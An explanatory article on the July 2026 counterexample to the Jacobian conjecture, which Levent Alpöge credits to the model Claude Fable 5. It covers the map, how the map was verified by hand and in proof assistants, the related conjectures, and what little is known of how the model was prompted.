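# How Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

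## What is the Jacobian conjecture, and who are Alpöge, Mathew and Fable?

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted three short polynomials on the social network X. They disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a claim in algebra that goes back to 1884. Alpöge thanked Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5 for the work. A computer can check the polynomials in seconds, but little is on record about how the model arrived at them.

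### Polynomial maps and the Jacobian determinant

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list, where each output is a polynomial in the inputs. In the Jacobian conjecture, the two lists have the same length. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) sends (1, 2) to (5, 2), since 1 + 2² = 5. The map that sends (u, v) to (u − v², v) undoes this, taking (5, 2) back to (1, 2) and every other output back to its input. This second map is also polynomial, so the first has a polynomial inverse. The map that sends (x, y) to (x², y) has no inverse of any kind, because it sends both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (1, 0), so the input can't be recovered from the output.

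The Jacobian determinant tests for this sort of trouble at one point at a time. It is the determinant of a square table of the outputs' partial derivatives, with a row for each output and a column for each input. For (x + y², y) the rows are (1, 2y) and (0, 1), so the determinant is 1·1 − 2y·0 = 1 at every point. Its absolute value is the factor by which the map scales tiny areas around the point, or tiny volumes in three dimensions. For (x², y) the determinant is 2x, which is zero along the line x = 0, where the map folds the plane over on itself.

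If the determinant is not zero at a point, the inverse function theorem of calculus guarantees that the map has an inverse on some small region around that point. Cook points out in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* that a map can have such a local inverse at every point and still send two distant points to the same place. The standard example, which uses functions that are not polynomials, sends (x, y) to (eˣ cos y, eˣ sin y), so x sets the output's distance from the origin and y sets its angle. The determinant is e²ˣ, which is never zero, so the map has an inverse near every point. But raising y by 2π moves the output once around a circle and back to where it began, so (0, 0) and (0, 2π) both land on (1, 0).

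The determinant in that example varies from point to point, but a map with a constant determinant can also send two points to the same place. The map with outputs √2·e^(x/2)·cos(y·e^(−x)) and √2·e^(x/2)·sin(y·e^(−x)) has determinant 1 everywhere, yet it sends both (0, 0) and (0, 2π) to (√2, 0). Both examples depend on sines and cosines, which repeat forever. A non-constant polynomial in one variable takes any given value only finitely often, so there was some reason to think that polynomial maps with a constant nonzero determinant would never send two points to the same place.

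### The conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is the claim that a polynomial map over the complex numbers has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere.

The converse is easy to prove. If one polynomial map undoes another, the chain rule implies that the product of their Jacobian determinants is 1, and two polynomials can multiply to 1 only if both are constants. The conjecture is hard in two or more variables but easy in one, where a constant non-zero derivative means that the map is ax + b, with inverse (u − b)/a.

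Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes the conjecture in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) as the assertion that local invertibility implies global invertibility. Over the complex numbers, requiring the determinant to be a nonzero constant is the same as requiring it never to be zero, because a complex polynomial that is never zero is constant. Over the real numbers the two conditions differ, since 1 + x² is never zero but is not constant. In the 1990s, Sergey Pinchuk found a real polynomial map of the plane whose determinant is never zero but which sends different points to the same point. This was not a counterexample to the conjecture because the map's determinant is not constant.

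The conjecture is a claim about all polynomial maps, so a single exception refutes it. The exception must have a constant non-zero determinant and send two different inputs to the same output. (The second property is necessary because, by an older theorem, any polynomial map from complex n-dimensional space to itself that never merges two points has a polynomial inverse.) Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, observes in Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* that either property is easy to get without the other. The map (x², y) merges points, but its determinant isn't constant. Chaining together simple steps like (x + y², y) keeps the determinant constant and soon produces a complicated-looking map. But any map made this way can be inverted by undoing the steps in reverse order, so it can't be a counterexample.

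### From Kraus to Smale, and the failed proofs

For decades mathematicians credited the conjecture to Ott-Heinrich Keller, who posed it in 1939. Rodríguez Díaz (2025), in *On the origin of the Jacobian conjecture*, traced the two-variable statement to an 1884 paper by Ludwig Kraus, who thought he had proved it. Kraus held one output fixed, treated x as a possibly multivalued function of the other, and tried to show that its values can never change places, which would mean there is only one. He correctly used the constant determinant to rule out an exchange where two values meet at a finite point. But values could also change places where some of them go to infinity while the outputs approach a finite value, and for that case he relied on a derivative that does not exist there.

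The exponential map above has the same feature. As x goes to minus infinity, the outputs approach (0, 0), a point the map never reaches. Rodríguez Díaz notes that controlling what happens at infinity is still the main obstacle to proving the two-variable case by algebraic geometry.

Keller's question concerned polynomials with integer coefficients. Lee says it covered any number of variables, while Yang (2026) says it covered two, in *Parametrized Jacobian Problem over $\mathbb{C}^n$ and its Complete Resolution*. In 1998 Stephen Smale, a Fields medalist, made the conjecture number 16 on a list of eighteen problems for the next century. He had drawn up the list at the request of Vladimir Arnold, who was acting for the International Mathematical Union.

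By then the conjecture had a reputation for false proofs. Lee names Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, two well-known twentieth-century mathematicians, among those whose arguments contained subtle errors. Su (2005), in *Proof of Two Dimensional Jacobian Conjecture*, announced a proof for two variables, revised it through 31 versions in under two years and then withdrew it. Han (2017), in *A proof of the Jacobian conjecture*, announced a proof for every number of variables, which the counterexample shows to be wrong.

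Stuart Wang proved the conjecture for polynomials of degree 2. In 1982, Hyman Bass, Edwin Connell and David Wright showed that if it held for degree 3 in every number of variables, it would hold in general. Their reduction adds variables, so it didn't directly help with the conjecture for any fixed number of variables.

Several specialists had doubted the Jacobian conjecture in print before it was disproved. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* explains a conjecture as something mathematicians believe but have not settled, which is too simple for this one. In 1997 Arno van den Essen suggested that the conjecture might be true in two variables and false in more. Tzuong-Tsieng Moh raised the same possibility in 1998, and so did Edward Formanek in 2011, who wrote that the strong evidence was all for the two-variable case. These remarks are not a survey of opinion,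 but they suggest that specialists had less reason to be surprised by the answer than by how short the counterexample is.

### Three dimensions and up, and the case that remains

Alpöge's map has three variables, but it also gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) extends the map by adding any number of variables that it leaves unchanged. The determinant stays at −2, and points that shared an output in three dimensions still share one if their extra coordinates agree. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, has since given new four- and five-dimensional examples in which a typical output comes from as many as twelve inputs.

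The padding trick cannot turn a counterexample into one with fewer variables, and the two-variable conjecture that Kraus stated is still open. In the most recent statement of its status, *Around the base ideal and the base locus of a Keller map* (24 November 2026), Enrich Lucas and Planas-Vilanova write that to their knowledge nobody has settled it.

The two-variable case seems to be different. A theorem of Jung and van der Kulk, which Yang recalls, states that every invertible polynomial map of the plane is a finite chain of linear changes of coordinates and steps like (x + y², y). The open question is therefore whether such chains account for all the maps with constant non-zero determinant. In three variables they do not account for all the invertible maps. Computer-assisted work has also excluded any two-variable counterexample of degree up to 100, whereas Alpöge's map has degree seven.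 A typical output of that map comes from three inputs, and S. Yu. Orevkov showed in the 1980s that this cannot happen for a two-variable counterexample. A close copy of the new map in the plane is therefore impossible, but a different kind of counterexample has not been ruled out.

Mathematicians are still working on the two-dimensional case. In September 2026 Alexander Borisov, Ofer Gabber and Adrian Vasiu proved the conjecture for a restricted class of maps, roughly those that place the space inside one with an extra coordinate and then drop a coordinate. theHigherGeometer (2026), who quoted their abstract on Mastodon, called it a solid positive result and added that the two-dimensional case is open in general. *Some arithmetical aspects of the two dimensional Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) returns to integer coefficients and looks for conditions on whole-number solutions that would apply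 only to two variables.

### Alpöge, Mathew and Fable

Alpöge is a number theorist, affiliated with Anthropic and Harvard in July 2026 according to Smithsonian Magazine. Alpöge's CV, which predates the job at Anthropic, lists an undergraduate degree from Harvard in 2014, a doctorate from Princeton in 2020 under Manjul Bhargava, and a junior fellowship at Harvard from 2021 to 2025. Most of the papers on the CV are about whole-number and rational solutions of equations, for example which integers are sums of two cubes, and none has the Jacobian conjecture in its title.

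Akhil Mathew, whom Alpöge's post thanks for asking about the problem, is a professor at the University of Chicago. His university page lists homotopy theory (a branch of topology) and arithmetic geometry as research interests. The Jacobian conjecture belongs to neither field, though it is closely related to arithmetic geometry. As Harvard undergraduates, Mathew and Alpöge shared the Mumford Prize for the most outstanding student of mathematics. According to his CV, Mathew completed his doctorate at Harvard under Jacob Lurie in 2017 and spent five years as a Clay Research Fellow.

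Claude Fable 5 is a large language model, a system that is trained on text and answers requests in writing. Anthropic released it to the public on 9 June 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that on 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access until 1 July. When Alpöge posted the counterexample, the public had had access to Fable for about three weeks in total.

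Fable has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners, but different safeguards. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, separate classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities, and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mathematics is not on that list, so anyone trying to repeat the discovery with the public version should normally get the full model. Amazon added a newer version, Fable 5.1, to its service on 1 September 2026.

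A language model on its own only produces text, so to calculate reliably it needs a program that runs the code it writes and returns the results. Fable is available in one such program, Anthropic's Claude Code, where a model can also start copies of itself and give each a part of the task. Anthropic advertised Fable as able to work unattended for longer than any earlier Claude model. It gave the example of the payments company Stripe, where Fable migrated a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, a job that Stripe estimated would take a whole team more than two months. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, described the model as writing its own test programs and checking its work before handing it over. These are sellers' descriptions, and they concern software and office work. Running code is particularly useful for the Jacobian conjecture because a computer algebra program can calculate the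 determinant of a candidate map almost at once.

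## What did Alpöge post, and how was it checked?

Alpöge's post opened with "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false". Alpöge thanked a friend for asking about the problem and Fable for working during the World Cup final. The rest of the post gave a polynomial map in three variables, with the claim that its Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant and that it sends three different points to the same point. Alpöge included no derivation or paper. New Scientist counted 216 characters in the counterexample, according to an extract in Human Progress' *AI helps disprove 87 year old mathematical conjecture*. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reported that the post had more than 20 million views by 21 July.

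Sources disagree about the date because of time zones. X encodes the time of posting in each post's ID, and this post's ID gives 02:19 UTC on Monday 20 July 2026, which was 10:19 on Sunday evening in New York. Gao gives the date as 19 July, while Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, give it as 20 July. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* says Alpöge posted while Spain and Argentina were still playing, but the final took place on Sunday afternoon, American time, and had ended hours earlier.

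### The map and its three points

The map takes three numbers x, y and z and returns three others. If F₁, F₂ and F₃ stand for the outputs, then

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

All the coefficients are whole numbers. The degrees are 7, 6 and 4. (*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* lists the degree of F₃ as 5, which is a slip, since its highest term is x³z.)

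Anyone can check by hand that two of Alpöge's points share an output. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term that contains x or y is zero. That leaves F₁ = z = −1/4 and F₂ = F₃ = 0, so the output is (−1/4, 0, 0).

At (1, −3/2, 13/2), the product xy is −3/2. Therefore 1 + xy = −1/2, and 4 + 3xy = 4 − 9/2, which is also −1/2. Putting these in gives

F₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

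F₂ = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The output is (−1/4, 0, 0) again, so the map has no inverse.

The remaining point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), differs from (1, −3/2, 13/2) only in the signs of x and y. Reversing both signs does not change xy or y², so F₁ stays the same. F₂ and F₃ change sign, but both were zero, so they remain zero.

The conjecture is about complex numbers, but none of this involves them. The three points have fractions as coordinates, so the map also fails to be invertible on real three-dimensional space.

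### The determinant

The other half of the claim is that the Jacobian determinant is the same everywhere. It is easiest to calculate at the origin, where only the terms of degree one affect the partial derivatives. Those terms are z in F₁, y in F₂ and 2x in F₃, so the table of derivatives has rows (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0). The only nonzero product in its determinant is 1·1·2, which is subtracted because its entries run from top right to bottom left. The determinant at the origin is therefore −2.

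The table is very different at (1, −3/2, 13/2), where its rows are (−9/16, −3/8, −1/8), (3/8, 25/4, 3/4) and (−17/2, −3, −1). Expanding the determinant along the top row gives 9/4 + 9/4 − 13/2, which is again −2.

Checking the determinant at two points doesn't prove that it equals −2 everywhere. A computer algebra program can prove this by treating x, y and z as symbols and expanding the determinant. Every term that contains a variable cancels, leaving −2, and the computation takes seconds at most. Exact arithmetic at enough points would also prove it. The determinant is a polynomial of degree at most 14, so if it equals −2 at every point of a 15 by 15 by 15 grid, it equals −2 everywhere.

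*Jacobian conjecture solution*, a post on the blog Quantum Calculus, gives the entire check in a few lines of Mathematica. The code defines the three polynomials, tests whether the points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) give the same output, and tests whether the Jacobian determinant equals −2. The blogger had assigned the conjecture to students as homework in 2018.

### From readers' replies to proof assistants

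Readers on X made the first checks. In *Fable“证伪”雅可比猜想，一纸公式破解百年数学难题！*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Li Jia (李佳) described how they used symbolic algebra, numerical calculation and exact arithmetic with fractions to confirm the constant determinant and the shared output. The online calculator Wolfram Alpha gave the same results. Antonov, in *Jacobian conjecture counterexample by LLM*, later ran the symbolic calculations in two programs and compared the results, in case one had a fault.

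A proof assistant reduces that risk further. It accepts a statement only after a program has checked each elementary logical step of the argument. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with the proof assistant Lean, told Roytburg that someone had already checked the result in Lean by the time he woke up on Monday. The post had gone up at 3:19 a.m. London time, so this took a few hours. Buzzard did not name the person in that interview. Ramos and colleagues cite two public repositories that appeared on 20 July: a Lean proof by D. Cureton and an independent verification by A. Harrison that includes a Lean certificate.

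Ramos and colleagues used a different proof assistant, Isabelle. Their entry in its public archive is dated 20 July on the web page and 21 July on the full document. They derived the determinant within Isabelle rather than importing it from a computer algebra program. To do this, they defined polynomials as expressions made from constants, variables, sums, products and powers, wrote down the rules for differentiating such expressions, and proved that the rules give the same derivatives as calculus. Once they had the nine partial derivatives, they proved that the determinant is −2 with three short commands.

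The entry then proves that the three points are distinct and share an output. It also proves that a map with a polynomial inverse never sends distinct points to the same output, so the entry itself proves that this map has no polynomial inverse. The longest part is a formal proof that adding variables to the map gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. Ramos and colleagues make no claim about two dimensions.

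Some statements of the conjecture require a determinant of exactly 1. Ramos and colleagues cover these by multiplying F₁ by −1/2. The three points still share an output, which is now (1/8, 0, 0). But this version has fractional coefficients, and Keller asked about maps with whole-number coefficients, which can have an inverse of the same kind only if the determinant is 1 or −1. Doubling y and z before applying Alpöge's map, and halving all three outputs afterwards, covers Keller's case because it gives whole-number coefficients and a determinant of −1. The three points have new coordinates but still share an output.

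Ramos and colleagues say they used AI to help write the Isabelle proofs. This matters less than it would in an ordinary paper, because Isabelle rejects a faulty step whoever wrote it. But Isabelle can't check whether the definitions express the Jacobian conjecture or whether the formulas are the ones Alpöge posted. A person has to read the definitions and formulas to confirm this, and in this entry they are short.

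### Certainty without a derivation

Alpöge claims that one particular map has two properties, and a reader can confirm both by calculation. Tao calls the verification extremely quick. Li wrote on the day of the announcement that the conjecture still counted as unsolved, since Alpöge had published no preprint and no referee had reviewed the result. That caution is understandable given the conjecture's record of false proofs, but it fits this case poorly. Su's withdrawn proof and Han's mistaken one were meant to show that every polynomial map of a certain kind behaves well, and referees are needed for such arguments because any step can be wrong.

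The check also doesn't depend on whether Fable derived the polynomials from a theory, found them by trial and error or copied them from a forgotten paper, because the determinant would be −2 in each case. Mathew told Roytburg that one can check that the answer is correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London similarly said, in the extract published by Human Progress, that the counterexample is simple to verify and many people have done so, but the question is how it was found.

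For the same reason, the Lean and Isabelle proofs are no evidence of how much of the work Fable did. The formulas offer at most a hint. Alpöge posted them partly factored, with 1 + xy appearing repeatedly, which might reflect how the model built the map, but they could equally have been factored afterward with a computer algebra program.

### Alpöge's replies and the related conjectures

Alpöge replied to some of the responses on X. According to Li, he joked about the conjecture's reputation as a graveyard for amateur mathematicians. He also said that the Dixmier and Poisson conjectures might be affected, and that he had led with the Jacobian conjecture because it is better known. Li paraphrases him in Chinese, so his exact wording may have been firmer or more guarded. The counterexample definitely affects both of the other conjectures, at least in three or more variables.

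The Dixmier conjecture is about the Weyl algebra, which consists of expressions built from n variables and the n operations of differentiating with respect to them. Suppose one replaces each variable and each differentiation with an expression in this algebra, and the replacements obey the same multiplication rules as the originals. The conjecture is that such a replacement can always be undone.

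A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture yields a replacement that cannot be undone. It replaces each variable with the corresponding output of the map, and differentiation with respect to that variable with differentiation with respect to that output. By the chain rule, writing down the new differentiations requires inverting the table of partial derivatives, which means dividing by its determinant. For Alpöge's map the determinant is −2, so the entries remain polynomials and the result stays inside the Weyl algebra. Undoing the replacement would give the map a polynomial inverse, which it doesn't have.

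The Dixmier conjecture is therefore false for three or more variables. So is the Poisson conjecture, the parallel claim about polynomials in n positions and n momenta, with the Poisson bracket of classical mechanics in place of the multiplication rules. Both remain open for one and two variables, including the one-variable case that Jacques Dixmier originally asked about in 1968.

Some other conjectures are equivalent to the Jacobian conjecture only when all dimensions are considered together, and turning Alpöge's counterexample into counterexamples to these takes more work. One is Wenhua Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture, which concerns repeatedly applying the Laplace operator (a sum of second derivatives) to powers of a polynomial. The usual method relies on Bass, Connell and Wright's reduction to degree 3. De Bondt (2026) gives explicit counterexamples to Zhao's conjecture in *Alpöge's counterexample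 to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture*. De Bondt also gives a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in 90 variables, which is impractical to check by hand even though each output is either one of the variables or one of the variables plus the cube of a linear expression.

People also began looking for a weaker statement that might still be true. Li mentions a suggestion from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 to keep the constant determinant and add the condition that no inputs escape to infinity while their outputs stay finite. That version is true, but it was already a known theorem. Alpöge seems to have had something else in mind, though he did not say what. According to The Next Web, he wrote that taking his counterexample apart seemed to show a glimmer of a positive result, and that a full write-up would follow.

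## What did Alpöge ask Fable to do, and what is known of its run?

Alpöge has not published the prompt that led to the counterexample, and the write-up he promised in July had apparently not come out by early December 2026. The only official description of the prompt is a one-sentence footnote in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a 10 August post about a different problem. According to the footnote, "a prompt including similar encouragement" helped Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture.

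The word "similar" refers to messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself", which another Anthropic employee had sent to Claude during work on the Riemann zeta function, so the July prompt contained encouragement of that kind. "Including" implies that it also contained something else, presumably at least a statement of the task. Anthropic doesn't say who wrote the prompt, though it was presumably Alpöge, or whether more messages followed.

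It isn't known whether Alpöge asked Fable to prove the conjecture, to disprove it, or to settle it either way. He might well have asked for a counterexample if he knew that several specialists doubted the conjecture in three or more variables. A more open request would have left Fable to choose which answer to pursue. Anthropic's phrase about helping Claude to disprove the conjecture describes the outcome, so it doesn't show what Alpöge asked for.

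### Mathew's question and the World Cup final

In his post, the other first-hand source, Alpöge thanks Mathew "for asking about it", as quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*. The phrase could mean that Mathew proposed the conjecture as a problem for Fable, or only that it came up in conversation. Roytburg, who quoted Mathew two days later, reports that Alpöge credits Mathew with suggesting the problem, but gives no account from Mathew of when or why he asked. Mathew wanted a "story" to go with the answer, which suggests that he had no explanation of the map at that point either.

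The post connects the final with Fable's work but gives no time for the friend's question, although Li writes that he asked it during the match. IBM's *AI cracked the conjecture. Humans called the play* describes Alpöge watching the match while the model worked, which is plausible but seems to be an inference from the same line of thanks.

If the thanks are literally true, Fable was working on the problem at some point during the final, which ended hours before the post went up. The run could have started days before the match or continued after it, so its length is unclear. It could even have started before Fable's public release, because Alpöge works at Anthropic and may have had early access to the model.

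### What Alpöge and Anthropic have not disclosed

Neither the post nor the footnote gives the length of the run, the number of messages or the amount of text Fable produced. It is also unclear whether Fable worked alone or directed copies of itself, and whether it could run code or search the web. Alpöge has not said whether he had tried the problem before, with Fable or an older model. Finding the map on the first attempt would be stronger evidence of the model's ability than finding it on the hundredth, and an announcement normally covers only the attempt that worked.

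Specialists have had no better information. Arno van den Essen, who had doubted the conjecture in print, received the map by email from a former student a few hours after the post. Almost eight weeks later, in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026) wrote that it was "not at all clear how the author had found this example", apart from his use of Fable. Van den Essen then worked out his own elementary route to a counterexample, but this isn't evidence of what happened in the session.

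Press reports have not supplied the missing details. Alpöge did not respond to Roytburg in July. According to 听雨 (2026), in *用Claude证明黎曼猜想的90后数学家，收到了致命威胁*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, he declined interviews in November, after he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American had to rely on dozens of people who know him for its profile. Anthropic did not respond when Konstantin Kakaes, who writes *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, requested comment for a November piece about authorship.

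Anything Fable now writes about the July session is at best a reconstruction, because such systems normally start a new conversation without the contents of earlier ones unless someone supplies them. The Next Web reports that when a user, Guy Tamam, showed Fable the counterexample, it replied that the "fable" in the credit was the same model family in a different conversation on a different computer, and that it had no memory of that conversation.

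The chain of thought, the text the model wrote to itself while working, would be much better evidence, but nobody has published it, and Anthropic hides chains of thought from ordinary users. *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation* describes an attempt to make a substitute. SonOfLilit, who is not a mathematician, showed the finished map to one copy of Fable and asked it for instructions that would lead another copy to the map without giving it away. The first copy then revised the instructions, removing details when the second succeeded and adding hints based on where it had gone wrong when it failed.

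SonOfLilit eventually had a successful run, but with hints that came from knowing the answer. These included working in three variables, looking for a map that typically sends three inputs to each output, and avoiding the standard reductions to degree 3. The experiment shows that Fable could find the map with this much help, but not how much help Alpöge gave, since he had no finished map to take hints from.

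It is also unclear what earlier work Fable had access to. theHigherGeometer quotes a statement apparently by Adrian Vasiu, one of the three mathematicians who proved the conjecture for a restricted class of maps in September. A draft of their paper had been online since 16 January 2025 without his knowledge, and he understood that it became "a feed of the AI models" after 18 months. The statement doesn't connect the draft to Fable's run. The dates also fit poorly with Fable having been trained on the draft, because 18 months after January 2025 is July 2026 and Anthropic had released Fable in June. The draft could have entered Fable's training data earlier than Vasiu supposed, or Fable could have found it through a web search during the session, but there is no public evidence for either.

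### The Riemann zeta run

The closest documented case is the work on the Riemann zeta function that Anthropic's footnote accompanies. The function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all of its zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line in the complex plane. By the summer of 2026 mathematicians had not proved this, but they had proved that at least 41.6% of those zeros lie on the line.

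Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. He let the model choose which mathematics to use, and it generated and tried 650 ideas. None worked, and Sumner asked it to try again.

This time Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, or copies of itself. Together they ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts and made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros. They also reviewed each other's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement. The two sessions, both in Claude Code, produced 31 million output tokens, which are words or fragments of words. That is roughly 20 million words of ordinary English.

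In these sessions, Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, but it did not prove the Riemann hypothesis. It combined recent papers by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh with a paper that Bombieri published in 2000. By Anthropic's count, two of the 60 subagents developed the key ideas, 13 contributed ideas to those two, and 30 tried to develop new ideas and failed. Another 13 checked the arguments, and the last two helped write the first version of the paper.

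Claude then had subagents review the proofs, look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. They also downloaded 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found the result. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Ralph Furman and Alpöge, examined the work, and another employee, Eric Easley, worked with Claude on a version for Lean.

In the zeta run, which Anthropic described three weeks after the counterexample, a Claude model found a new theorem for someone who could not have told it which methods to try. This makes it more believable that the July prompt contained little or no mathematics. Short announcements can also leave out a lot of failure. If Anthropic had published only the theorem, nobody outside would have known about the 650 discarded ideas or the 30 subagents that found nothing.

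Its numbers are a poor guide to the July run. Sumner used an unreleased model, whereas Alpöge thanked Fable. The zeta result is a proof, and many of the subagents checked arguments that could have failed at any step. A program can test a candidate for a Jacobian counterexample in seconds, so a run that looked for one would need far less checking, though it might still have needed a lot of searching. Sumner also sent encouragement in messages throughout the run, while the footnote mentions a single prompt, so Alpöge may have put all of his into the opening request.

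### How Alpöge usually works with Claude

Sumner and Alpöge also differ in what they could contribute. 听雨, drawing on the Scientific American profile, describes how Alpöge generally worked. He joined Anthropic in the summer of 2024 and had long been trying Claude on hard mathematical problems, some from his own field, number theory, and others from colleagues. He would set a group of agents, running internal versions of Claude, to work on a problem in directions he chose. He sent promising results to a few outside experts he trusted and continued based on their comments.

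Fable's output could run to thousands of pages of calculation that even specialists found hard to read. Alpöge used another language model to turn it into mathematics that people could discuss. He did not need to understand every subject in depth.

Mathew's question fits this pattern, since it came from a colleague and concerned a problem outside Alpöge's field. If Alpöge followed his usual practice in July, he used several agents and gave them some direction. But 听雨 doesn't tie the description to the Jacobian session, and Alpöge might have treated a question from a friend around the time of a football match more casually. Given the reference to internal versions of Claude, the "fable" of the post may also not have been quite the model that the public could use.

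Alpöge has disclosed much more about how he and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean community has verified the proof. Alpöge published a note with the proof that includes Claude's rough timeline from 6 October to 16 November. He says he mainly handled the overall ideas and direction, while Claude carried them out. Claude also supplied at least one crucial idea, which was to repeat a certain operation about √X times for a weighted sum of length X.

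Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that the AI could not have proved the hypothesis without extensive guidance from Alpöge. Kakaes agrees that the proof seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model, and adds that this sets it apart from other recent results obtained with AI. He doesn't name the Jacobian counterexample, but if he counts it among those results, he thinks that Alpöge's expertise was not essential in July. It would be risky to assume that Alpöge and the model divided the work then as they did for the Riemann proof in November. That proof took six weeks and fills more than 17 million lines of Lean code, while the counterexample consists of three polynomials.

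### Why encouragement might matter

Encouraging a language model could plausibly work, because the model learns from its training text what tends to follow a given request. Before July, nearly everything written about the Jacobian conjecture treated it as open, and much of it concerned failed proofs. A model asked to settle the conjecture might therefore survey the known results, or make a few attempts and report that the problem is too hard. A model told to expect success and keep going could make many more attempts.

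Anthropic gives a similar explanation for the zeta run. It says Claude was sceptical at first, possibly because its training had taught it about the difficulty of open problems and the limitations of AI models, and that encouragement seems to have helped. This is only an impression, since Anthropic doesn't describe a comparison run with the same request and no encouragement. The second session also involved much more work than the first, which might explain its success regardless of Sumner's messages.

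After the announcement, people who asked models about the counterexample met with disbelief. When Cook asked Claude about the conjecture, it replied that no one had found a counterexample and that mathematicians were divided on whether the conjecture was true; its training data predated the post. Another user gave the map to Claude Code, which verified the result in seven different ways.

In a broader test, 14 models from different developers, not including Fable, received the map and its three points without access to web search. Seven of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, confirmed the counterexample. Five rejected it, arguing incorrectly that the determinant is not constant. MiniMax M3 reached its length limit before it answered, and Claude Opus 4.8 would not commit to an answer without more information. The conclusions were similar when the prompt attributed the formula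 to a cat jumping on a keyboard.

These tests are only indirect evidence about encouragement, because doubting a claim is different from declining to try. A model that doubts that a given map is a counterexample can calculate the determinant, which settles the question whatever the model expected. The five wrong answers came from bad algebra, which running code would probably have prevented. A model that doubts it can find a counterexample has no such calculation to do. If it stops early, it finds nothing, and its failure seems to confirm the doubt. Encouragement would matter most here. Measuring its effect would require giving a model the same search many times, with and without encouragement, and comparing how long it kept going and how often it succeeded.

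### Was it a one-line prompt?

According to The Next Web, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki cautioned that the result did not come from a one-line prompt and that searching for such a counterexample takes real insight. Naskręcki was himself waiting for Alpöge's write-up, so this was an expert's inference about what happened.

He may well be right that the search took insight, but the insight need not have been in the prompt. Sumner's opening request was short and contained no mathematical method, yet with more prompting it led to a new theorem. An OpenAI researcher has said that an internal version of the company's Codex model found essentially the same map on its own. We can't tell from the footnote whether Alpöge's prompt supplied the insight, because Alpöge could have added encouragement to a single line or to several pages of mathematical suggestions.

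According to the blog post *the tool is not the author*, Alpöge steered Fable towards particular regions of the search and used it to check far more polynomials than a person could. Nothing that Alpöge or Anthropic has published about the session describes such steering. Roytburg writes that Alpöge had spent a decade using algorithms on exactly this kind of problem, which would make expert steering more likely, but Alpöge's CV suggests that he worked in number theory instead.

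Two IBM specialists gave different explanations on the company's podcast. Ambhi Ganesan attributed the result to someone who could steer the model really well. Olivia Buzek said that a human could have solved the problem and that "the model tried more things". Neither cited any knowledge of the session, and both seem to have applied their general views of AI to a case with little public information. Buzek's explanation is easier to examine without Alpöge's help, because anyone can estimate how many polynomials a search would have had to try.

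## Could the map have been found by trying polynomials one after another?

Buzek's explanation cannot be right if "tried more things" means that the model tested polynomials at random, because there are far too many to try. But a search that assumes the right symmetry is small enough for an ordinary computer to finish in hours.

### Counting coefficients

A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients. Each term of the Jacobian determinant is a product of three partial derivatives of degree six, so the determinant can have degree 18. A polynomial of that degree has 1,330 coefficients, and for a counterexample all of them except the constant must be zero. Tao compared these 1,329 conditions with the 120 free coefficients and concluded that brute force was "highly unlikely" to locate the map. A map has three polynomials, so a fairer figure is 360 free coefficients, which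 is still far fewer than the number of conditions.

The outputs of Alpöge's map have degrees 7, 6 and 4, which lowers the number of coefficients to 120 + 84 + 35 = 239. The determinant then has degree at most 6 + 5 + 3 = 14, which lowers the number of conditions to 679.

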